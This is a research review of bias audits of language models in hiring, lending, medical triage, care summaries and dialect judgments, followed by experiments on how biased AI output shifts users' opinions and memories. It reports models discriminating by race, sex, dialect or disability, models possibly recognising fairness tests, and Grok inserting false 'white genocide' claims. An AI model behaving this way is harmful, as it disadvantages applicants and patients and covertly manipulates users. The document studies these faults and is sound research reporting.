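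In a study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favored minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. If that pattern were general, it could explain why audits so often disagree. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four applications.

The researchers planned 36 tests, one for each combination of three areas, four group comparisons and three kinds of answer. At the usual threshold of one false alarm in 20, chance alone would make nearly two of the 36 look significant, so they used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. None of the 36 results met it. In hiring, Black names got a "yes" 0.2 percentage points less often than White names, with a plausible range from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

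A few results came close. The models rated applications with Black names about 0.05 points higher than those with White names in both hiring and lending, and in lending a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 tests. The models may well favor Black names very slightly when rating applications. In triage the difference was practically zero.

### What the null result excludes

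Finding no bias proves little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether theirs could by planting artificial biases in some of their triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.5 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.1 or less.

They also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out biases as large as those Lukk had published, which were an advantage of 0.090 points in ratings and a penalty of 0.067 positions in rankings. In all three areas, the data rule out a ratings advantage that large. They rule out a rankings penalty that large only in hiring, after the researchers collected 12,000 additional rankings of individual applications. In lending and triage, the test could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty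 as large as Lukk's.

The yes-or-no results rule out an average hiring gap across these models and profiles as large as the 2 or 3 points found in GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They limit the possible gap in any single model much less. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 points favoring Black names in Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested. If the other four had no gap, Qwen's would add only about 0.2 points to the average, which is at the edge of the plausible range, so both findings can be true.

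Vohra and Ravikiran also did not test fuller prompts. They used minimal instructions with no company description, a setting in which Karvonen and Marks's models had looked fair too. Names were the only signal of group membership, so the result does not cover dialect or disability, which have produced different results in other tests.

### Models that can tell it is a test

Another possible objection is that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A request to rank four identical applications under four different names is an obvious test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models such requests afterward and asked what they were for. When the options included a test of fairness, the models chose it every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described 89 percent of the requests as fairness tests.

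The models gave all four identical applications the same rank every time, which was correct because the instructions allowed ties. This doesn't by itself suggest that they were hiding a preference, since they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Such a test can't show whether a model would favor one group when the candidates really differ.

The researchers therefore built disguised sets of four applications that differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. No single request looked like a test, but a bias would show up across many of them. When the models answered in their own words, they labeled only 2 percent of the disguised sets as fairness tests. With the multiple-choice question the figure was 70 percent, but the question evidently suggested that answer,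 since the models also chose it for 74 percent of similar sets in which all the names were from the same group.

The disguised sets also revealed no clear bias, so the null result in hiring probably isn't explained by models recognizing the test. The possibility of such recognition is still a good reason to distrust audits that show a model two obviously identical candidates side by side.

### First on the list

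In the same rankings, being at the top of the list raised a candidate by 0.11 positions. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest group effect, although the data aren't enough to tell which was really larger. The order of applications is irrelevant to merit and usually easy to shuffle, so this fault is easier to fix than most.

Older models were far more sensitive to order. *Fragile preferences* reports that when GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman, it picked whoever was in its preferred position 92.8 percent of the time. It chose the woman 54.8 percent of the time. An employer that always listed applicants alphabetically could therefore have given some of them a large, arbitrary advantage. This would become discrimination if the order correlated with ethnicity, as surnames often do.

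Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that the order of candidates affected direct comparisons between them. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes. Numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified candidates more reliably than pass-or-fail decisions did. Scoring each candidate separately therefore looks like the safer option for employers.

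### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in the models they tested, in what they asked for and in how they signaled a person's group.

| Audit | Models | Answer requested | What differed between versions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Name | Women higher, Black men lower |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Yes or no, with company details | Name or college | Up to 12 points toward Black candidates and women |
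| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023 to 2026 | Yes or no | Name | GPT-3.5 toward White names and men, most others the reverse |
| Keita and colleagues | Mostly older or small models | Salary | Name, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Men 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models from 2026 | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | Name | No clear gap |

The age of the model matters, but it can't fully explain the audits' findings, since results differ even for the same model. GPT-3.5 favored men when it chose whom to interview and women when it gave scores. GPT-4o-mini favored women in Gao and colleagues' audit and men in Keita and colleagues', where the masculine wording seems to have caused the difference. Models can also discriminate in opposite directions at different stages of hiring. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more likely to advance women, while the DeepSeek model that estimated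 salaries gave men about 1.5 percent more even with the wording held constant. An employer using such models might interview more women and then pay them less than men.

Bias also varies with the kind of software. In 2024, University of Washington researchers found that three models favored White names 85 percent of the time when ranking résumés. These were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Because they aren't chatbots, they may never have gone through the post-training that seems to have pushed chatbots the other way. The 85 percent figure measures how often White names came out ahead, not by how much, so it isn't comparable to a gap of 2 or 3 points.

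The realism of the prompt seems to make the biggest difference. Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps when they added details that any real employer's prompt would contain. Nobody appears to have repeated their test on the models that Vohra and Ravikiran found to be nearly neutral. The fairest reading for now is that names alone have little effect on recent models in simple tests, but that this doesn't establish how the models behave inside an employer's own system.

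A design mistake can also make an audit show a bias that doesn't exist. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. They found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, and when they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Paired audits are supposed to prevent this error, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting it.

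### A small gap over 10,000 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, half from each of two equally qualified groups, and lets a model decide who gets an interview. The disfavored group will get fewer interviews than the other group, and the difference will be 5,000 times the gap in their interview rates.

| Gap | Percentage points | Interviews missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 0.14 | 7 |
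| GPT-3.5, race | 2.12 | 106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 3.01 | about 150 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, sex | 5.80 | 290 |
| Largest gap in Karvonen and Marks's abstract | 12 | 600 |

Each of the 106 people in the second row suffered a real loss, but none of them could know it. The employer wouldn't notice either, since a difference of 2 percentage points between groups could easily reflect different qualifications. Only an audit with thousands of pairs can detect the bias. In an audit with 500 pairs, the same gap would mean about 20 pairs favoring White names and nine favoring Black names, which could happen by chance.

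US regulators have a rough test for such differences, the four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who mostly work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, build the rule into an automated audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. GPT-3.5 would easily pass the four-fifths test on race, because it advanced Black names about 98 percent as often as White ones. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment would also pass. Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail on sex, because it advanced men about 79 percent as often as women.

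A name-based gap can be unacceptable even if it passes the four-fifths rule. The rule screens for disparate impact among groups whose qualifications may differ, so some difference in selection rates is normal. In a paired audit the qualifications are identical, so even a small reliable gap is evidence of disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues draw the same conclusion about employers who respond to the race a name suggests.

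These figures assume that the employer follows the model's recommendations. If a recruiter reviews them first, the result also depends on how closely recruiters follow AI advice, which experiments on people can measure.

### One model, many employers

Discrimination by human employers varies between companies. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could say with high confidence that 23 of the 108 companies discriminated. In principle, an applicant can look for work at the other companies.

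Applying elsewhere helps a rejected applicant less when many employers use the same model. Suppose five employers each reject half of their qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. If they all ask the same model the same question and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 50 percent. The number of rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second, the same people are rejected every time. A group that the model disfavors would also face that bias at all five employers, instead of only at the most biased ones.

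Real employers advertise different jobs and write different prompts, so the true figure would lie between these extremes. Karvonen and Marks found that details about a company could change a decision, so an applicant rejected by one employer could still be accepted by another. But the bias was in the same direction whether the company described was Meta, General Motors or Palantir. None of these audits followed the same applicant through several employers' systems, so it is unknown how often a shared model rejects the same person more than once. The question matters for suppliers such as Workday, which faces a discrimination suit over screening software that many employers use.

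Bias in a shared model is also easier to correct than the habits of recruiters at 108 companies, which would take years to change. The developer of a widely used model could remove the same bias at once for every employer that uses it.

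## Tests in medicine, care, credit and housing, and of dialect and disability

Most hiring audits signal a person's group only through a name. Medical files often include the group explicitly, and a person's writing style can suggest it. Researchers have used both kinds of cue in paired audits that ask models to judge patients, borrowers and defendants. The answers were not used to decide anyone's treatment, loan or sentence, so the results are evidence of how models tend to behave but not of injury to anyone.

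### One emergency, 32 patients

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published an audit of this kind in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases and repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, keeping the symptoms the same but changing details such as race, sexuality, income and housing status. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

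The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, but summaries disagree on the baseline. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* compares the rate with clinical need, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares it with the rate for other groups. Only the first comparison would show that the assessments were unnecessary.

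A doctor can have good reasons to treat two patients with the same symptoms differently. Someone who sleeps on the street can't easily rest, keep a wound clean or come back if the pain gets worse, so a doctor might reasonably admit them sooner. Depression is more common among gay and transgender people than in the general population, which is a reason to ask about it. But a patient's income doesn't affect whether they need a scan, and it is hard to think of a medical reason to recommend an invasive procedure because a patient is Black. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences Omar's team found.

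Even a defensible difference can be far too large. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100 percent of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41 to 73 percent for similar groups with GPT-4o. At 100 percent, the recommendation no longer depends on the symptoms. A gay man with a broken wrist would get the same recommendation as one who had stopped eating and sleeping. Screening might only annoy the man with the broken wrist, but it treats his sexuality as a symptom and could distract a busy doctor from his injury.

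*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar fault in OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. The test covered 100 emergency cases with 20 sociodemographic labels. OpenEvidence was consistent on triage, tests and treatment, but it recommended mental health screening in 78 to 87 percent of answers about homeless patients and 47 percent of those about Black transgender women, compared with 9 percent when the patient had no label. A likely reason is that guidelines specify how to triage chest pain but leave more room for judgment about whom to screen for depression.

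### When the model has to choose one patient

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-5 to choose which of two patients should get scarce care. They presented 30,618 choices across seven scenarios, including a place in a home monitoring program and an early appointment with a specialist. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, and varied eight other attributes, including race, occupation and donations to the hospital.

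The table shows how often GPT-5 would choose a patient with each attribute over one with the comparison attribute, according to a statistical model that averages over the two orders in which the patients can appear. A neutral system would score 50 percent.

| Attribute | Compared with | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 81% |
| Black | White | 66% |
| Asian | White | 63% |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 32% |
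| Friend of the institution's leader | No connection | 31% |
| High-status job | Hourly service job | 31% |

Hospitals have often done the opposite by giving donors and well-connected patients preferential treatment. GPT-5's preference could be defended as a tie-breaker in favor of people hospitals have neglected. But the instructions didn't include one, and a White patient with an hourly job who lost out would never know why.

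The design probably exaggerates the effect. GPT-5 had to choose between two people with equal claims, so only irrelevant details distinguished them. It also chose the first patient 77 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found practically no difference in triage when they tested other models, allowed ties and signaled race only by name.

ChatGPT Health, the health service OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, also showed no clear racial bias. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients. But the test was too small to establish whether the service is biased. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points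 lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, and a 14-point gap would be a serious harm.

In one case from that test, a 23-year-old man had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency care. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in four of eight answers when he was described as Black and in one of eight when he was described as white. If race made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time, so this case alone is weak evidence of bias.

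ChatGPT Health's clearer fault, which affected everyone, was underestimating some emergencies. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to the emergency department. Those answers covered only asthma and ketoacidosis, and ChatGPT Health made no such errors with strokes and other textbook emergencies.

The direction of bias also depends on the model. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tested seven models on triage. Llama 3.1 gave American Indian men the highest priority of any group, while Claude 3 Haiku gave them the lowest. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. A hospital therefore can't infer much about its own software from a test of another model.

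### Softer words about women

Language models also write documents that people use to make decisions. In England, local authorities arrange long-term care for older people, and some care services use language models to summarize case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using real notes about 617 people in London, whose average age was 82. He used a language model to make a second version of each note with the person's sex reversed, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

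Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma, released the same year, described the same needs more plainly for men than for women.

| Word or topic in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
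| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

In one pair, the summary described Mr. Smith as an 84-year-old with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about Mrs. Smith, the summary read "despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had invented a diagnosis, so the gap between men and women came mostly from leaving out women's problems.

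As with sanitized history, only someone who has read the full notes can see what a summary leaves out. Suppose a care manager must choose which of 20 people to visit first and has time to read only the summaries. The manager reads that Mrs. Smith is independent and puts her near the bottom of the list. She waits longer for a visit, and may get fewer hours of help if the first impression lasts. She can't contest the summary because she doesn't know that a man with her notes would have received a different one. Rickman expects an in-person visit to correct some of this, but not all.

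Gemma's summaries were more negative about men than about women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more negative description can get a person more help. Measuring only tone would therefore have misidentified men as the disadvantaged group.

Rickman did not measure whether care managers decide differently after reading such summaries. Gemma used only about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women, and the pairs of summaries he quotes are among the clearer examples. Both models were small 2024 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the notes were at most 500 words long. Even so, this is some of the most realistic evidence from any audit, because social workers wrote the original notes about real people. It also suggests an easy remedy, since a council could run the same test and choose Llama 3 over Gemma.

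### Loans and homes

Names made no clear difference in the lending part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, although the models approved 56 percent of the applications and so had plenty of room to favor one group. But lenders also set interest rates, which the audit did not ask the models to do. A borrower who pays 6.5 percent instead of 6 percent on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 pays about $98 more a month, or about $35,000 over the term. She might never suspect discrimination, because the bank approved her application.

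Landlords discriminate on the basis of voice alone. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which callers who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get appointments to see homes in mostly white areas. A model that sorted tenants' emails could similarly discriminate on the basis of grammar, and an audit that changed only the names would not detect it.

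Recommendations need a different kind of test from decisions. If two families with the same income and number of children ask a chatbot where to live, an auditor can compare the schools, rents and poverty rates of the neighborhoods it suggests. A family that gets a worse list is better off than a rejected applicant because it can still look elsewhere, but it would have to know that the other list existed.

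### What a model infers from dialect

African American English has its own grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" marks something that happens regularly. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether such features alone change how a model describes the speaker. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard English version of each, into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.

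The basic measure is the ratio of the probabilities a model gives a word after the dialect and standard versions of a tweet. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.0004 after the dialect version and 0.0002 after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, which means the model associates laziness more with the dialect. Averaging the logarithms over many tweets removes much of the noise from individual sentences. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two varieties and got similar results overall.

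Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It most strongly associated speakers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist.

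In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. No court would convict anyone on a tweet alone, so these figures don't predict real verdicts, but they show that the models' association with the dialect can affect decisions as well as descriptions.

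Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models had a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English, and found that neither could adequately explain the results. Human listeners made similar judgments in an earlier experiment. They thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

### Newer tests of dialect

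Two later studies complicate these findings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models were asked for scores from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, and all three scored the dialect versions worse on most traits.

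They measured each gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models scored tweets one at a time, the gap in articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69, while the gap in determination was below 0.2. Putting the two versions side by side usually widened the gaps, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters because employers often have to compare candidates directly.

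Some of these gaps may reflect formality more than race. The models had to rate the tweet rather than its author, and a casual tweet is arguably less "sophisticated" than a tidied-up version. This explanation is much weaker for the intelligence ratings, since both versions express the same idea.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The training narrowed the gaps for some traits but widened them for others, so it is not yet a reliable fix.

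In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. The member of the group was the user rather than a third person. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others signaled the group through African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. The models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black. They almost never refused requests in dialect, and their answers to those requests were slightly closer to a reference text from Wikipedia.

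Better service came with less protection, and the answers to dialect speakers were also more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías's dialect prompts were partly written by a language model and sound like caricatures (one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so real speakers might get different answers. The study also measured how the models served a user, not how they would judge one who applied for a job.

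### Disability on a résumé

According to a review cited by Keita and colleagues, field experiments have found that employers discriminate against disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Keita and colleagues also describe a 2024 test in which Glazko and colleagues added disability-related awards to a résumé and changed nothing else. GPT-4 ranked the résumé lower with the awards than without them.

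An award should help a candidate or, at worst, make no difference. If GPT-4 gave the award any credit, the penalty for the disability must have been larger than the drop in rank. GPT-4 may instead have treated the award as irrelevant to the job and marked the résumé down for padding. An auditor could test which explanation is right by comparing a disability leadership award with an ordinary leadership award.

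Instructions to be fair reduced the bias in Glazko and colleagues' test, but similar instructions failed to prevent racial and sex bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit once the prompt included details about a company. Glazko and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is several generations old. Their result is a good reason to test current models for disability bias, but it doesn't establish how those models behave.

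### Does training only hide the bias?

Hofmann and colleagues offer an explanation that could account for many of these findings. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training data and use post-training to discourage it. They pay less attention to indirect signs such as dialect, so the associations with those signs remain.

Hofmann and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained further using people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans, when named as a group, improved from −0.22 to 1.05. Those for speakers of the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers conclude that such training teaches models to conceal their racism. A simpler reading is that it changed the response to the group's name but not to the dialect.

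If post-training suppressed models' reactions to explicit group labels but not to indirect signs of group membership, naming a person's group should make little difference, while indirect signs should still produce the old prejudices. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Cue | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| African American English, unnamed | Negative | Negative |
| African American English, named in the prompt | Weaker bias than when unnamed | Often stronger in side-by-side comparisons |
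| Race stated in a choice between patients | No difference | Strong preference for nonwhite patients |
| LGBTQIA+ label in an emergency case | No difference | Far more mental health screening |
| Award that mentions disability | No difference | Lower rank |
| Black name in lending or triage | Negative | No clear gap |
| Historically Black college on a résumé | Negative | Preference for Black candidates |

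The explanation fits the original dialect results but does not fit most of the other results. Names are indirect signs, yet they hardly change recent models' answers, possibly because auditors have used names for decades and developers know to check for them. Stating a person's group still changes the answers a great deal. In Gandhi and Balas's test the change favored minority patients, which looks like another overcorrection. Haq and Saldías found more refusals for users who said they were Black.

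The test in which Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because they told the models that a tweet was in African American English but not that its author was Black. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of Black people without changing how they rate a named dialect.

Post-training could strengthen a bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers to teach the language model which ones to prefer. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often scored such texts lower. A language model trained with those scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even if the developers did not intend this.

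A better explanation is that models learn a separate reaction to each cue, and that post-training changes the reactions developers think to check, sometimes too much. That would explain why models can ignore the name Lakisha, favor a patient described as Black and still rate the writer of a tweet in African American English as less intelligent. This is still a guess, because these studies used different models and asked for different decisions. Researchers could test it by giving one current model the same loan application several times, each time adding only a name, a stated race, a sentence in dialect or a membership.

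## Experiments on people who use biased output

The audits and history tests measured what models produce. To find out whether biased output changes what people believe or decide, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive either biased output or something else, then compare the two groups.

### Two protests, four summaries

For the experiment in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the US population, read about two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of color and led to the first ethnic studies departments.

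Each participant read either Wikipedia's summaries of both events or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data and had it write from that point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school and college courses should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones, and 3.36 after the conservative ones. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant.

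### How accurate text can change an opinion

Like a museum label, a short summary has to be selective, and accuracy doesn't determine what to keep. Here are two invented summaries of the Seattle strike:

- Some 65,000 workers stopped work in support of shipyard workers who wanted better pay. Strikers ran kitchens that fed thousands of people.
- A strike by 65,000 workers shut down much of Seattle. The mayor called it an attempted revolution, and it ended without a raise for the shipyard workers.

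Both statements are true, but the first gives readers a reason to associate strikes with solidarity, and the second with disorder and failure. Word choice can have a similar effect, since the same event can be called a "protest" or "unrest".

Shu and colleagues call a slant "latent bias" if the model produces it without being asked, and "prompting bias" if a user asks for it. They found that GPT-4o also tended by default to frame other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way, even when it wasn't instructed to act as a historian.

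However, the experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which is not perfectly neutral. If Wikipedia's two summaries leaned slightly conservative, a balanced GPT-4o summary could have produced the same difference in opinion scores. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of source affects readers' opinions, but not which source is fairer.

### How small is a tenth of a point?

A difference of 0.10 points would result if one reader in ten moved a full step on the scale and the other nine didn't move. It equals 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary between people. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries made no difference.

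The estimate is also uncertain, so the evidence that an ordinary, unprompted summary changes opinions is weak. With about 480 readers in each group, the published figures imply a plausible range of very roughly 0.01 to 0.19 points. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each political group, which fits poorly with the overall result.

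The evidence for deliberate slant is stronger. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, of 0.17 points.

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), senior author Daniel Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, because participants read only two summaries. It also provides little evidence about the harm from Grok's post on Auschwitz. Someone who thinks slightly better of strikes after reading an accurate text is not obviously harmed, but a reader who believed Grok would have formed a false belief about a genocide.

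### Suggestions that finish a sentence

AI can also influence people while they write. In an experiment described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

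Jakesch worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others at Cornell University on two further experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and always favored testing, and they could accept these by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

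On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the new information can't fully explain the shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier so they could measure any change. Those who used the assistant, now based on GPT-4, moved toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

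In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people offered suggestions accepted none, but their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the other participants from the start. But people who disliked testing were presumably the most likely to reject arguments for it, which would make a shift in this group harder to find.

### Why the warnings failed

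According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation, and now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* similarly reports that fake videos influenced people's judgments about whether a man was guilty of a crime, despite warnings.

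The experiments weren't designed to find out why writing with the assistant changes opinions. People might adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, or infer from the essay what they must think. The assistant's arguments might also be fresh in their minds. Any of these would help to explain why the warnings failed, because a warning can make someone distrust the assistant without helping them recognize which of their thoughts came from it.

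The shift was about five times as large as the one GPT-4o's default summaries produced. But the Cornell researchers deliberately made their assistant one-sided, and an ordinary product would usually be less biased. None of the essays was directly about a protected group. A manager who writes a performance review with an assistant that uses softer words about women might come to believe those words, but these experiments didn't test that.

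### Edited photographs and false memories

Images can change what people remember as well as what they think. For *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs for about five seconds each. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of images. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice or changing a runner's ethnicity. A third group saw short AI-generated videos based on the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos based on the edited ones.

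The researchers then asked about details of the original photographs and counted each wrong answer as a false memory. For the 12 photographs that AI had altered in some groups, the averages were:

| Second set of images | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for those who saw only originals. Edits to the people in the photographs caused the most errors. Participants who saw the edited photographs answered 42 percent of the questions about people incorrectly, compared with 19 percent for those who saw only originals.

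The effect is large, but it may not last. Participants saw two similar pictures within minutes of each other, so some probably just confused the two, and nobody retested the participants the next day. The researchers note that the false memories arose even though a label described the images as enhanced. But every group saw such a label, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced false memories.

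These results apply best to edited pictures of events people have already seen, such as a protest in the news. They apply less well to the fake portraits of Auschwitz victims on Facebook, because most people who saw those had presumably never seen the real photographs and so had no memory of them to distort.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose what people would read, write about or look at. In ordinary use, a biased chatbot has an effect only if the subject comes up. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People quickly noticed, but they might not notice a more subtle attempt.

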